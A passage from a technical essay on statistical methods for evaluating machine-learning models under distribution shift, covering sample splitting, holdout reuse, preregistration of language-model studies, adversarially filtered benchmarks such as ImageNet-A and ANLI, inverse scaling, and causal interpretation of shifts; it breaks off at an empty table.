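Cherian and Candès extend the method from groups to distribution shifts. A group gives each patient a weight of 1 or 0, while a shift can give any nonnegative weight, such as 3 for each portable film and 0.5 for each fixed one. Cherian and Candès doubt that a user can learn much about the shifts that occur in practice from the worst case in a convenient set. They prefer to give a bound for every shift in the set, so that a user in a new environment can look up the bound for a shift that resembles it.

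### Choosing on some films and testing on others

Sample splitting avoids the need to count comparisons. The team randomly splits each hospital's 500 films in half, uses the first halves to find the hospital where the model's performance looks worst, and tests that hospital on its second half. The luck that made the performance look bad in the first half doesn't affect the second. Because the test has only 250 films, its standard error is 2.5 points and the smallest significant drop is 5.0.

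The two halves must be independent, so if a patient has two films, both belong in the same half. The team must also use the second half only once and report the result. The second half then gives an unbiased estimate of the drop, which a Bonferroni correction does not.

Cherian and Candès recommend splitting the data when the auditor wants to find the groups as well as test them. The auditor can train a decision tree on one half to divide the patients into groups with high and low error rates, then test those groups on the other half.

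The table compares the costs in a case where one hospital truly loses 6 points and the other 19 lose nothing.

| Design | Labelled films | Smallest significant drop | Chance of detecting the bad hospital |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name one hospital in advance | 500 | 3.5 points | 90% if the team names the right one |
| Choose on half the films, test on the other half | 5,250 | 5.0 | 43% |
| Test all 20 with Bonferroni | 10,000 | 5.4 | 62% |
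| Choose on all the films, test on 500 new ones | 10,500 | 3.5 | 80% |

Splitting has a lower threshold than Bonferroni but detects the bad hospital less often, because with 250 films the team picks the wrong hospital a third of the time. It does save labels, since the team has to label the second half of the films only for the hospital it chose.

Naming a hospital in advance needs by far the least labelling, and it is the best design for a team with a good theory. To match Bonferroni's 62%, the team must have at least a 69% chance of naming the right hospital. A team that picks at random has a 5% chance. The last row is the strongest argument for looking first. A team that has already labelled 10,000 films can raise its chance of detection from 62% to 80% by labelling another 500, which is 5% more work. This assumes that the hospital can supply new films and that nothing there has changed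 in the meantime.

### Using the second set more than once

Teams rarely stop after one test. If the drop disappears in the second half, somebody will suggest another hospital or a different age group based on the results so far. Each new choice then depends partly on what the team has seen in the second half, and after enough rounds the team has searched that half too.

Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, demonstrated this with pure noise. They gave an imaginary analyst 10,000 training examples and a holdout set of 10,000 examples reserved for testing. Each example had 10,000 random measurements and a random yes-or-no label. The analyst kept the measurements that correlated with the label in the same direction in both sets, then combined the best 500 into a classifier. The classifier's accuracy was over 63% on both sets,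 but its true accuracy was 50%.

One remedy is to limit how much each answer reveals. If a team has received ten yes-or-no answers, there are at most 2¹⁰, or 1,024, possible sequences of answers, and so at most 1,024 tests it could run next. A Bonferroni correction for all of these tests is valid even though the team chose its next test based on earlier answers. The correction raises the smallest significant drop at one hospital from 3.5 points to 7.3.

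Dwork and colleagues' main method, Thresholdout, lets the analyst ask more questions. The analyst can study the training set freely but can reach the holdout set only through a program. For each question, such as the error rate in some subgroup, the program compares the averages in the two sets. If they differ by less than a threshold, with some random noise added, it returns the training average, and the analyst learns only that the two roughly agree. Otherwise the analyst has overfitted, meaning that the finding reflects chance features of the training set, and the program returns the holdout average, again with noise. After it has done this a set number of times, it stops answering questions. The noise keeps any single example from having much influence on the answers. This idea comes from differential privacy, a technique for protecting personal data.

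In the noise experiment, Thresholdout kept the analyst from overfitting to the holdout set. When 20 of the measurements had a weak but real link to the label, the analyst still found a good classifier.

The theorem behind the method assumes that the holdout examples are independent draws from one distribution. The number of questions can grow exponentially with the size of the holdout set, but the number that reveal overfitting can grow only with its square. *The Generic Holdout* (2018) criticises the second limit and proposes a holdout that returns only yes or no.

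For a hospital team, the constants are a bigger obstacle. The theorem requires about 4.5 million holdout films to guarantee 20 answers to within 5 points with 95% confidence, even with a budget of 1. Dwork and colleagues say the values in their proof aren't meant for direct use, and their experiment worked with 10,000 examples and looser settings. But a team that copies those settings loses the guarantee and is relying on a simulation.

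### When the number of attempts is unknown

Suppose a paper reports a drop of 6 points at one hospital, measured on 500 films. As a single test, this has a p-value of 0.08%, which remains significant at the 5% level after a Bonferroni correction if the team tried no more than 62 shifts. The result would be good evidence of harm if the team tried 20 hospitals, but not if it tried four age boundaries at each of them, which makes 80 attempts. If the paper doesn't mention the attempts, readers can't tell which of these happened and can't apply the correction themselves.

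Often the team itself doesn't know how many tests to count. It may have run only one test, on patients over 68, because it saw errors cluster there. If the errors had clustered elsewhere, it would have tested another group. A correct count includes the tests it would have run on other data. According to a Google post that announced the reusable holdout, every choice that depends on earlier results multiplies the number of analyses that could follow, and it is often impossible to describe them all in advance. Dwork and colleagues consider correction easy only when the full set of tests is known and doesn't depend on the holdout data.

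The team could correct for every group it might have tested. With the 59,049 groups that ten yes-or-no attributes allow, a group of 50 films would need a drop of about 28 points to count as significant. Few real shifts are that harmful, so the correction would limit false positives but also miss most real drops.

Readers can interpret a single test on new films without knowing how many shifts the team tried beforehand, but they do need to know how many such tests the team ran.

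### Registering a study for the next model

Researchers who work with language models have trouble keeping any data unseen, because anyone can run a released model again within seconds. The protocol in *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* addresses this by running each registered study on the first qualifying model released after its registration.

The researchers tested this on two questions with known answers. In one, models judged whether 100 peer reviews from 2020 were written by people or by AI. The true share of AI text is presumably zero, and the researchers counted a result as manipulated if a model labelled at least 3% as AI. In the other, models judged which day had fewer calories in 100 pairs of food diaries from consecutive days. The second day is lower about half the time, and a result counted as manipulated if a model labelled the second day as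 lower in at least 53% of pairs. The researchers ran 11 configurations, which differed in prompts and settings, on 20 models from four companies. For each manipulated result, they checked whether the same configuration also produced a manipulated result on the next model released.

| Task | Manipulated results | Blocked on the next model | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peer reviews | 23 | 17 (73.9%) | 53.5% to 87.5% |
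| Food diaries | 44 | 32 (72.7%) | 58.2% to 83.7% |

In the registered trial, one review configuration and six diary configurations crossed the line on the last model before registration. Only one of the seven, a diary configuration, crossed it again on the first eligible model after registration, so the protocol blocked the other six.

In the diary task, 27% of the manipulated results carried over to the next model, but about 25% of all valid results crossed the threshold. A configuration that had worked on one model was therefore hardly more likely than any other to work on the next, which suggests that most of the diary manipulations were luck. A model that guessed at random on each of the 100 pairs would reach 53% about 31% of the time. Registration can't lower that rate, but it stops the researcher from picking the lucky configuration.

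In the review task, 12% of all valid results crossed the threshold and 26% of the manipulated results carried over to other models, so some configurations probably misled several models in the same way. Four of the six that carried over put ten reviews in a single prompt.

Waiting for a newer model without registering would not give the same protection. Four of the six models released after the registration still had at least one configuration that crossed the threshold, and a researcher free to search would have found it. The protocol also seems to reduce detection very little and add only a short delay. When the researchers built real effects into the diary data, the next model detected them about as often as a second run of the same model did. A researcher who registered on a random day during the study would have waited a median of about ten days.

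The protocol still let through about a quarter of the manipulated results. Choosing the configuration strategically raised that share somewhat in some settings, although the protocol still blocked at least 60%. A researcher could also register several configurations privately and report only the one that carries over. If each of five independent configurations has a 27% chance of carrying over, the chance that at least one does is about 80%. Some registries make this harder by blocking near-duplicate plans or by publishing every plan after a delay.

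The evidence is narrow. It comes from two yes-or-no tasks with 100 items each, and it relies on fixed thresholds where most studies would use significance tests. The protocol is also limited for measuring shifts because it changes the model and keeps the items. This suits claims about language models in general, but a hospital that wants to know about version 3 of its classifier needs new films.

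### From development to confirmation in stages

A team can also explore on some shifts, fix its rules, and then confirm on other shifts. Zhou and Lin did this in August 2026 in *When Does Dynamic Ensembling Pay Off?*. They used five models, all trained on source data, that predict a number such as a house price. On a shifted target, a user can combine the five predictions with one fixed set of weights, or use different weights in different regions of the input space. Regional weights are more flexible but can go badly wrong. Zhou and Lin built a diagnostic that uses 205 labelled target examples to predict whether regional weights will reduce the error.

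| Stage | Date of the frozen plan | Source and target pairs | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Development | None | 5 | Build the diagnostic and settle on eight regions |
| First held-out batch | August 3 | 5 | Test the diagnostic |
| Second held-out batch | August 4 | 2 | Test it again under the same rules |
| Prospective batch | August 4 | 4 | Test a procedure that chooses how to combine the models |

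Before the first held-out batch, they wrote down whether they expected regional weights to help on each pair. They were wrong on two of the five. They expected no gain on emissions from gas turbines, which had the largest gain, and a small gain on incomes in different US states, where there was none. The diagnostic correctly indicated whether the weights would help in both cases. Without the written expectations, they could easily have described both results as unsurprising.

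Across the first 12 pairs, the diagnostic had a rank correlation of 0.98 with the actual gain. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because five of the 12 are development pairs. Zhou and Lin had used those five to choose eight regions, partly because the diagnostic performed well with that choice. The correlation fell to 0.83 when they added the four prospective pairs, and it was 0.40 on those four alone. Four pairs are too few to show a real decline, but selection during development would produce a drop on new data.

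The study also shows that splitting a single sample helps. The diagnostic sets its weights on four fifths of the 205 examples and scores those weights on the remaining fifth, rotating which fifth is held out. A version that set and scored the weights on the same examples had a correlation of only 0.36.

The procedure in the prospective batch combines free choice with a correction. It fits six alternatives to the fixed weights, picks the one that does best on 92 further target examples, and uses it only if the improvement exceeds 2.42 standard errors. A single test would need only 1.64, but the threshold is higher to allow for the choice among six. The plan required Zhou and Lin to keep every run, including failures, and limited how much worse than the fixed weights the procedure could do. The procedure stayed within those limits. It kept the fixed weights in 10 of 12 runs and reduced the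 error by 11% and 16% in the other two. It also rejected an alternative whose error would have been 30 times that of the fixed weights.

Zhou and Lin call their registrations "within-project". They chose the public data sets themselves and dated the plans in their own records. They say they registered the prospective batch before downloading or inspecting its data, but readers have to take their word for it. *What Does a Harness Repair?* (2026), a set of four studies of a language model, has the same weakness, which its researchers acknowledge. For one plan, they recorded the freeze date only in a private repository and published a hash, a short code computed from the plan's text. Anyone with a copy of the plan can use the hash to check that the text is the same, but not to find out when it was written. An outside registry would have provided independent evidence of the date, but the researchers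 would still have influenced which shifts they faced unless somebody else had chosen the data sets.

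## Whether failures found by searching hold up on new data and new models

Researchers who search for failures say they find real weaknesses that other models share. Critics reply that some of the failures found by searching against one model are quirks of that model or examples with doubtful labels. If a hospital reads that a classifier fails on certain medical images, it will want to know whether its own classifier, from another company, fails on them too.

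A failure can be replicated in three ways, which support different conclusions:

- **New examples.** The model also fails on other inputs that fit the same description. The weakness then concerns a kind of input, and not only the items in the test set.
- **New training runs.** The same network, trained again from a different random start, fails on the same items. The failure is then not an accident of one run.
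- **New model families.** Networks with a different design or different training data fail on the same items. The difficulty is then common to several kinds of model.

### ImageNet-A

Hendrycks, Zhao and colleagues (2019), in *Natural Adversarial Examples*, built ImageNet-A, a set of 7,500 photographs that fool image classifiers. They chose 200 ImageNet classes in which a mistake would be glaring and downloaded user-labelled photographs from websites such as iNaturalist and Flickr. Their adversary model, whose errors decide which examples enter the test set, was a pair of ResNet-50s, a widely used image-recognition network. They ran both networks on ten crops of each photograph and deleted the photograph if either network got any crop right or gave the correct class more than 15% confidence. They then limited how often any one confusion could appear, such as a Persian cat mistaken for a lynx,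 and picked clear photographs by hand.

For dragonflies, the team started with 81,413 photographs. The filter left 8,925, and the limit on repeated confusions cut those to 1,452. The team picked 80 of these, though they could have picked hundreds more.

These counts give a rough idea of how common the failures were before filtering. The filter kept 11% of the dragonfly photographs, all of which both networks misclassified. If the users' labels were right, each network's error rate on the whole pool was at least 11%. The true rate was probably higher, because the filter also removed some photographs that the networks misclassified. For example, if a network gave "dragonfly" 20% confidence and another class 60%, its answer would be wrong, but the 15% rule would remove the photograph. Wrong user labels would lower the true rate, because they make correct answers look like errors. The pool's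 error rate therefore can't be determined from scores on the filtered set.

Other networks also did badly on the final set, although they had not been used to select it. Ordinary classifiers usually correctly classify at least 90% of standard ImageNet photographs from these 200 classes.

| Network | Relation to the filter | Accuracy on ImageNet-A |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, trained from scratch | New training run | 2.2% |
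| DenseNet-121 | Different design | 2.2% |
| ResNet-152 | Same design with more layers | 6.1% |
| ResNet-50, first trained on a larger collection | About ten times as much labelled data | 11.4% |
| Res2Net-152 | Modified building blocks | 22.4% |
| DeiT-base | Transformer, a design without convolutions | 28.2% |

DenseNet-121 got almost all of the filtered photographs wrong. If its errors were unrelated to ResNet-50's, it would have scored about as well on them as on unfiltered photographs, so the two networks tend to misclassify the same photographs. Wrong labels can't explain much of this, since the graduate students who built the set estimate that they would get about 90% of the photographs right.

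The strict filter probably helps the failures transfer. The team deleted any photograph that either network nearly got right, leaving those on which both were furthest from the correct answer. A retrained network is unlikely to get these right by luck. The result therefore applies to ResNet-50's worst errors, and transfer may be weaker for its ordinary ones.

DeiT dates from 2020, so the table doesn't show how well current models do. Within the paper, changing the architecture raised accuracy from 2% to 28%, so the weakness was common to the classifiers of the time but more severe in some than in others.

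### AFLite and 18 language models

Phang and colleagues tested whether the choice of adversary model matters, using text instead of photographs. AFLite is an adversarial filtering algorithm that researchers usually apply before they divide the data into training and test sets. Phang and colleagues modified it so that test examples never influence the filter:

1. Train the adversary model on a small part of the training data, then use it to turn each example into a list of numbers.
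2. Train a simple classifier on the numbers for a random selection of training examples. Have it label the remaining training examples and all the test examples. Do this 64 times with different random selections.
3. Give each example a predictability score, which is the share of the simple classifiers' answers that are correct.
4. Delete every test example that scores at least 0.75. Also delete the most predictable training examples that reach this score, up to a fixed number per round.
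5. Repeat from step 2 with the remaining examples, until too few training examples reach the score or the training set has shrunk to a chosen size.

The team filtered the data with each of 18 pretrained language models in turn as the adversary, then scored all 18 on each filtered set. They trained the scored models separately from the adversaries and averaged over three runs of each. In two of the four tasks, MNLI and SNLI, the model must decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. The other two, Cosmos QA and SocialIQA, are multiple-choice tests of common sense.

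On the full MNLI test set, most models scored between 80% and 90%. When the set was filtered with the strongest adversary, a large version of DeBERTa, no model scored above 45%, and guessing gives about 33%. Stronger adversaries generally produced harder test sets on all four tasks, although most models stayed far above chance on the common-sense tasks. A filter built with one model also lowered the scores of others, which is evidence that failures found by searching carry over to new models. However, the weakest models did slightly better on three of the tasks when the adversary was stronger, so some of the difficulty was specific to strong models.

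The rankings are harder to reconcile with the searchers' view, because the order of the models changed with the adversary, particularly on MNLI and SNLI. Phang and colleagues say that filtered sets may be unreliable for comparing models, or that the remaining examples may be so hard that most models are close to guessing and their order is due to chance. Either explanation is a reason not to use such a set to choose between models.

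Filtering also hurt the adversary model more than the others. When a model was tested on a set filtered with its own pretrained version, it usually fell several places in the ranking, and it never rose. Random reshuffling would explain some of this, since a model that starts near the top has more room to fall than to rise. But models also tended to lose more accuracy than the others on sets filtered with themselves, which reshuffling doesn't explain. The effect remained after a new round of training on the task, so it comes at least partly from what the model learned in pretraining.

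Annotators also agreed less with the labels of the examples that remained after filtering. Five annotators had labelled each MNLI test example, and an average of 4.4 of them had chosen the recorded answer. In the set filtered with the strongest adversary, the average was 3.7. An example needed at least three matching votes to enter the original data, so many of the remaining examples were close to the minimum. Phang and colleagues can't tell whether these examples are hard, ambiguous or mislabelled.

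Label errors matter for the dispute because a mislabelled example can look like a weakness that all good models share. Asking people to check the labels can reveal the mistake, which testing more models can't do.

### Examples written to fool one model

ANLI, like MNLI, tests natural language inference. People wrote its examples to fool BERT-Large in the first round and RoBERTa-Large in the second and third. Phang and colleagues trained a range of models on MNLI and SNLI, then tested them on each round. In the first round, about half the models scored at chance, while the stronger ones did significantly better. In the later rounds, most scored at chance, and only the largest DeBERTa models did better.

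RoBERTa-Large scored markedly below chance on the two ANLI rounds that writers had built against it. Guessing on hard questions would score about chance, so the model must have chosen wrong answers more often than guessing would, and the writers had looked for questions on which it did. The team had trained this copy without any ANLI examples, so it was not the exact model that the writers had tested their questions on. The writers had therefore found weaknesses that survived retraining but were worse in RoBERTa-Large than in most other models.

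The team found a similar pattern in AdversarialQA, a set of reading questions each written to fool one of three models. Questions written to fool stronger models were harder for all models. But the team tested only two of the adversary models used in these collections, so they consider the evidence for an extra penalty on adversary models weak. They recommend using many models and not measuring a set's difficulty with the model that helped to build it. This fits Bowman's argument that a low score means little unless we know how the examples were collected.

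### The Inverse Scaling Prize

Other researchers search for tasks on which larger models do worse, a pattern called inverse scaling. *Inverse Scaling* (McKenzie, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2023) describes a public contest to find such tasks. Entrants submitted at least 300 examples, with plots of how GPT-3 models of different sizes performed. The organisers then tested the entries on private models from Anthropic and DeepMind to catch tasks that exploited a quirk of one model series.

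Of 99 submissions, 11 won prizes. In one winning task, Memo Trap, the model must end a famous saying with an unusual word, but larger models are more likely to give the familiar ending. In another, Redefine, the prompt changes the meaning of a symbol, for example by setting π to 462, and the model must then give the first digit of π. For most winning tasks, the trend held in the majority of model series.

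Label errors are unlikely to explain these trends. McKenzie and colleagues point out that anyone could create inverse scaling by swapping the "true" and "false" labels in a simple quiz. So they had people answer a sample of questions from every winning task, and these answers matched the labels at least 98% of the time.

The 11 winning tasks passed a test on private models from new families, but this test was also part of the search, because the organisers used its results to choose the winners. Entrants in the first of the contest's two rounds could also receive results on various models before improving their task and submitting it again.

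Wei, Kim and colleagues (2022) ran a cleaner test in *Inverse scaling can become U-shaped*, trying the 11 tasks on Google's PaLM models. The largest had 540 billion parameters and about five times the training compute of any model in the contest. Performance kept falling with size on only four tasks. It rose throughout on one, and on the other six it fell at first and then recovered, giving a U-shaped curve.

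Wei and colleagues suggest that many of the tasks contain an easier "distractor" task. A small model can do neither and guesses. A medium-sized model does the distractor task and so gets the real one wrong, while a large enough model can do the real one. When the team added one worked example to the prompt, the four falling curves became U-shaped or flat.

How many of the original findings held up depends on which model sizes are compared. McKenzie and colleagues object that on some U-shaped tasks the largest PaLM was still worse than the smallest. This was true of four of the six (Memo Trap, Modus Tollens, Resisting Correction and NeQA). Performance kept falling on another four tasks, so the largest model did worse than the smallest on eight of the 11. Most of the failures therefore remained in the largest model, but the forecast that performance would keep getting worse was wrong for the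 six U-shaped tasks.

### Retests and new searches since 2025

In *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025) ran nine of the winning tasks on three reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer. They varied the length of the reasoning instead of the size of the model, so their results don't test the original trends. But the scores show that newer models no longer make some of the old mistakes.

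| Task | Largest PaLM (2022) | GPT-4 (2023) | Claude Sonnet 4, o3 and o4-mini (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Modus Tollens, a rule of logic | Recovering, but below the smallest PaLM | Near-perfect | All above 98% |
| Hindsight Neglect, judging bets by their odds | Strong recovery | 100% | Most near-perfect |
| Repetitive Algebra | Best of the PaLM models | Near-perfect | Most near-perfect |
| Memo Trap | Slight recovery, but below the smallest PaLM | Worse than every GPT-3 model | Reasoning helps o3 and o4-mini, but hurts Claude Sonnet 4 |

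The Modus Tollens result quickly became outdated. In the contest, accuracy in most model series fell from nearly 100% at small sizes to nearly 0% at large ones. The correct answer to every question was "yes", so a general preference for "yes" could produce the high scores and a general preference for "no" the low ones. The Memo Trap failure lasted longer and still affected GPT-4.

Gema and colleagues also searched for tasks on which longer reasoning lowers performance. In one, a model is told that someone has an apple and an orange, given some irrelevant mathematics, and asked how many fruits there are. With longer reasoning, Claude Opus 4's accuracy fell from nearly 100% to between 85% and 90%. OpenAI's o3 was more stable.

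The team then replaced the mathematics with irrelevant remarks about AI alignment, cognitive biases or philosophy. In this replication with new examples, the failure almost disappeared, and the largest drop was about 2 points. It would therefore have been too broad to describe the original failure as "irrelevant text misleads models that reason for longer".

In October 2026, Saxena, Suglia and colleagues looked for inverse scaling in models that answer questions about images (*On the Limits of Scale*). They compared 19 models from four families on subtasks of standard benchmarks, such as reassembling a jigsaw. They counted a case whenever a smaller model answered at least five more questions correctly than a larger one from the same family, on a subtask of at least 20 questions. They found 375 cases in 10,434 comparisons.

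Many of these cases could be luck. If two equally good models disagree on 25 questions, the smaller one will win by at least five about 21% of the time. Saxena and colleagues call their significance tests exploratory because they selected the cases using the same data. Only 133 cases, or 1.3% of all comparisons, were significant at the 5% level before any correction, and luck could have produced more than that if every pair of models had been equally good.

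The strongest cases are too lopsided to be luck. On a subtask about detecting fake images, a model with 2 billion parameters got 30 questions right that a model with 30 billion got wrong, and the reverse never happened. If the two models were equally good, the chance of this result would be about one in a billion, or about one in 100,000 after a Bonferroni correction for all 10,434 comparisons.

However, that result may reflect a problem with one model more than an effect of size in general. The same 30-billion-parameter model also lost to three other smaller models on this subtask, and it got no question right that any of them got wrong. The jigsaw subtask is better evidence of a weakness shared by larger models, since smaller models beat larger ones by wide margins in two families from different developers. These results also held when the answer options were reordered.

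Of the 222 eligible subtasks, 115 had at least one case. Of these, 73 had cases in only one family, 29 in two, and 13 in three or more. Most of the subtasks flagged by the search therefore had no cases in a second family, although two of the families had so few models that there was little chance of finding a reversal in them.

*Brevity Constraints Reverse Performance Hierarchies in Language Models* (2026) identifies 115 of 1,485 problems on which small models beat large ones. Because the problems were selected for having such a gap, the fact that all 115 gaps favour small models is not evidence that the effect is systematic, though the paper treats it as such. The reported averages on these problems, 66.1% for small models and 41.5% for large ones, would be informative only if they came from answers that were not used to select the problems.

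### What evidence would settle the dispute

These studies mostly keep the examples and change the model.

| Search | New examples | New training runs | New model families |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-A | No | Failure persists | Failure persists, but less in newer designs |
| AFLite | No | Extra penalty for the adversary persists | Scores fall, but rankings change |
| ANLI | No | RoBERTa-Large stays below chance | Most models at chance in later rounds |
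| Inverse Scaling Prize | No | Not tested separately | Most trends persist, but many reverse in larger models |
| Gema and colleagues' fruit-counting task | Failure nearly disappears with other distractors | Not tested separately | Severity varies |
| Saxena and colleagues' benchmark search | Only reordered answers | No | 13 subtasks recur in at least three families |

OODSelect's test on held-out models has the same gap, whereas Johnson and colleagues did collect new images to check people's descriptions of a failure.

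Hendrycks and colleagues describe several patterns in ImageNet-A failures that could be tested this way. For example, they noticed that classifiers associate snow with shovels and rely heavily on colour and texture. To test the first pattern, a team could photograph shovels with and without snow and keep every photograph, whether or not a model classifies it correctly. Another of their experiments suggests that the failures share no simple pattern. After further training on 80% of ImageNet-A, a ResNet-50 still classified less than 2% of the remaining photographs correctly.

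A decisive study would need to search for failures with at least two models from unrelated families. Suppose a team has two chest X-ray classifiers, A and B, each 80% accurate on a large pool of films. It uses A to search one random half of the pool for failures and B to search the other half. Radiologists who can't see the classifiers' answers then check the labels. The team retrains both classifiers and tests them on both sets of failures.

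Suppose the retrained A scores 10% on the films the original A got wrong, and the retrained B scores 50%. The original A scored 0% on them, 80 points below its accuracy on the whole pool. Of those 80 points, 10 disappear when A is retrained, so they came from the luck of one training run. Another 40 disappear when B replaces A, so they reflect weaknesses specific to A. The remaining 30 reflect weaknesses that A and B share. If B's failures give similar numbers, both sides are partly right, and the study measures how much. The searchers would be right if each classifier did about as badly on the other's failures as on its own, and the critics would be right if each did badly only on its own.

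To measure how much harm a described property such as inverted colours does, the team would still need to collect new films with that property, whether or not a classifier misreads them. The team could register the same test for the next classifier released to find out whether the weakness will last.

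## Whether a shift fixed in advance supports a causal claim

If a team registers a test at Hospital 7 and finds the predicted 6-point drop, it has an unbiased estimate of how much worse its classifier does there. If the team then explains the drop by saying that Hospital 7's scanner lowers accuracy, it is making the causal claim that switching to that scanner, and changing nothing else, would make the same classifier commit more errors.

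Suppose each patient could have one film taken on the home scanner and another on the new one. Call the two films X₀ and X₁, and the patient's diagnosis Y. Then

scanner effect = E[ℓ(f(X₁), Y) − ℓ(f(X₀), Y)]

Both terms in the scanner effect use the same model, patients and labels, but the shift effect compares one group of patients at the home hospital with a different group at Hospital 7. To estimate the scanner effect from the shift effect, the team has to hold fixed everything else that affects error, or measure it and account for it.

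### How selecting failures mixes causes

It is hard to identify a cause from a test set made of a model's failures, because the set contains errors of every kind, including some that the model may not have made.

Suppose 5% of the labels in a pool of 10,000 films are wrong, and a classifier gives the true diagnosis on 95% of films. Of the 9,500 films with correct labels, it misreads 475. Of the 500 with wrong labels, it gives the true diagnosis on 475 and is marked wrong each time. The team collects 950 failures, and half of them are label errors, although only 5% of the pool is mislabeled.

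The share of failures that are label errors grows as models improve, and would be 84% for a classifier that is right on 99% of films. This assumes that the labellers' mistakes and the model's are unrelated. If both tend to go wrong on the same blurred films, the share will be lower. Phang and colleagues found lower annotator agreement after adversarial filtering, as one would expect if some of the selected failures are label errors.

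Selection can also create false patterns among the causes. Suppose the classifier is right on 83% of films from fixed machines and 68% of films from portable ones, and 5% of labels are wrong for both. Label errors then make up 20% of the failures from fixed machines and 10% of those from portable machines. The share is higher for fixed machines because the classifier makes fewer mistakes of its own on their films, but a team that studied only the failures might conclude that the radiologists label those films carelessly.

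### Confounding in a prespecified shift

Fixing the two hospitals before testing avoids both problems, because the team scores every sampled film, whether or not the classifier misreads it. But the hospitals still differ in their patients, scanners and labelling rules. Such a difference confounds the comparison if it affects the error rate and is correlated with the property the team has named.

Suppose the team registers a prediction that Hospital 7's scanner brand will lower accuracy, and accuracy falls by 6 points. The home data show that Hospital 7's larger share of portable films would by itself lower accuracy that much, so the brand may have no effect even though accuracy fell as predicted.

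The team could account for the portable films by comparing the classifier's accuracy at Hospital 7 and at home separately for each type of film. If accuracy is the same within each type, the whole drop comes from the changed mix of films, not from the scanner brand. This works only for recorded differences. If Hospital 7's patients are sicker in ways that don't appear in the data, the comparison will still mix the effect of illness with that of the scanner.

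### The matching step in ImageNet-v2

Even a recorded difference can be hard to remove if the measurement is noisy. *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (Recht et al., 2019), which introduced ImageNet-v2, planned for this kind of confounding by matching new images to old ones on selection frequency. The match failed because each frequency came from only about ten annotators.

Engstrom and colleagues give a simple model of how much such a match can miss. Suppose selection frequencies in the candidate pool follow a beta distribution with parameters α and β, a flexible curve between 0 and 1, and those in the original set follow one with parameters α + 1 and β. If n annotators rate each candidate, the matched set is a mixture of the two distributions:

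share that still follows the candidate pool = (α + β) / (n + α + β)

When α and β both equal 2, the share is 29% with ten annotators and 9% with 40. It keeps falling as annotators are added but stays above zero for any finite number of them.

Engstrom and colleagues first reweighted the new images to match the old ones on the readings from 40 annotators, which reduced the original 11.7-point drop to 5.7 points. Those readings were still noisy, so the team estimated the remaining bias in two ways. A jackknife, which recalculates a result with one reading left out at a time, gave a drop of 4.6 points, though the team thinks it probably still corrects too little. A statistical model of the true frequencies gave their final estimate of 3.6 points.

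The original 11.7 points were a real shift effect, since models did score that much lower on the new images. The correction changes the explanation, because most of the drop came from less clear images and less of it can be due to other causes, such as researchers having tuned their models to the old test set. Engstrom and colleagues suspect that even the remaining 3.6 points include some bias from data collection, because some annotators accept images more readily than others and their statistical model doesn't account for this.

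A hospital team could make the same mistake. Suppose the true severity of patients' illness averages 10 points higher at Hospital 7, and the team matches patients on a score in which noise accounts for 30% of the variance. If true severity and noise are normally distributed with the same spread at both hospitals, the matched patients at Hospital 7 will still be sicker by 3 points on average, even if the team registered the match in advance.

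### Changing one property at a time

The most direct remedy is to make the change oneself. A team that suspects inverted colours can take 500 films from the home hospital, invert each one, and run the classifier on both versions, so that the patients and labels are identical. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) calls tests on such matched inputs contrastive evaluations.

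Pairing also makes the estimate more precise. Suppose the team darkens the 500 films to imitate Hospital 7's scanner. The classifier now misreads 40 films it had read correctly, and correctly reads 10 it had misread. Accuracy drops by 6 percentage points, with a standard error of 1.4 points. Two separate samples of 500 films with the same accuracies would give a standard error of 2.7 points.

However, the other scanner may also differ in sharpness or contrast, so a darkened film may not match one from that scanner. The paired test shows the effect of darkening, but the team needs further evidence that darkening is the difference that affects the model's performance at Hospital 7. If one hospital owns both scanners, it can assign patients to them at random. Patients will then differ between scanners only by chance, and the comparison will measure the combined effect of all the differences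 between the scanners.

When researchers can't edit the inputs, they can split existing data along a chosen property. Navarro, Ortega-Kral and colleagues (2026) did this in *ControlledShifts* for models that predict where a vehicle will go next. They ranked or grouped about 45,000 recorded driving scenes by one property, held out about 15% at one extreme for testing, and trained the models on the rest. As a control, they also split the scenes at random.

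One of the models used only the vehicle's own past path, with no map and no data on other road users. The table shows how much the final displacement error (the distance between the predicted and actual end points) grew on the held-out scenes. Each model makes six predictions per scene, and only the closest one counts.

| Held-out scenes | Model that sees only the vehicle's own path | Four full models |
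|---|---|---|
| Random | +1.2% | −0.7% to +1.3% |
| Many background road users, removed from the scene | +12.3% | +21.3% to +27.4% |
| High safety relevance | +3.0% | +8.1% to +21.2% |
| Distinct road layouts | −4.6% | +7.6% to +36.6% |

The random split is a good control because it shows that testing on held-out scenes does little harm to performance in itself. Navarro and colleagues go further and say that only the induced shift varies, since all scenes come from the same data set. This is doubtful for the shift involving background road users, whom human annotators had judged irrelevant to the vehicle's decisions. The researchers held out the scenes with the most background road users and then deleted those road users, which changed both the selection of scenes and their contents.

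The simplest model receives no data about other road users, so neither their number nor their removal can affect it directly. Its error still grew by 12.3%, and in metres it grew more than any other model's (1.4 metres, against 0.5 to 1.0). The vehicles in these scenes must therefore move in ways that are harder to predict, which may also explain part of the full models' increase in error. A cleaner test would be to score the models on the same crowded scenes with and without the background road users.

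The result for road layouts is more convincing. There the simplest model's error fell while the full models' errors rose, so harder vehicle paths are an unlikely explanation for the rise. (The simplest model did miss the correct end point by a wide margin in slightly more scenes.)

### Reproducing an observed shift

A team often notices a change in a deployed model's inputs long before it has the labels to measure the effect. It may then try to reproduce the change on older, labeled data. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues, 2026) shows that this requires knowing how the change came about.

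Their example is a music streaming service whose model predicts which users will cancel their subscriptions. Recorded activity has fallen, and either of two causes could explain it. Users may be listening less, in which case more of them will cancel. Or the software may have failed to match some users with their listening records and entered zeros, in which case those users are as likely to stay as before.

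The researchers simulated both changes and compared two ways of estimating the model's new performance. One assumes that the users have changed, and reweights the old users so that their recorded activity resembles the new data. The other, optimal transport, assumes that only the recording has changed, so it moves the old activity values towards the new ones but keeps the old labels. The table gives the average error in the estimated F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1.

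| What really changed | Assuming performance is unchanged | Assuming the users changed | Assuming the recording changed |
|---|---|---|---|
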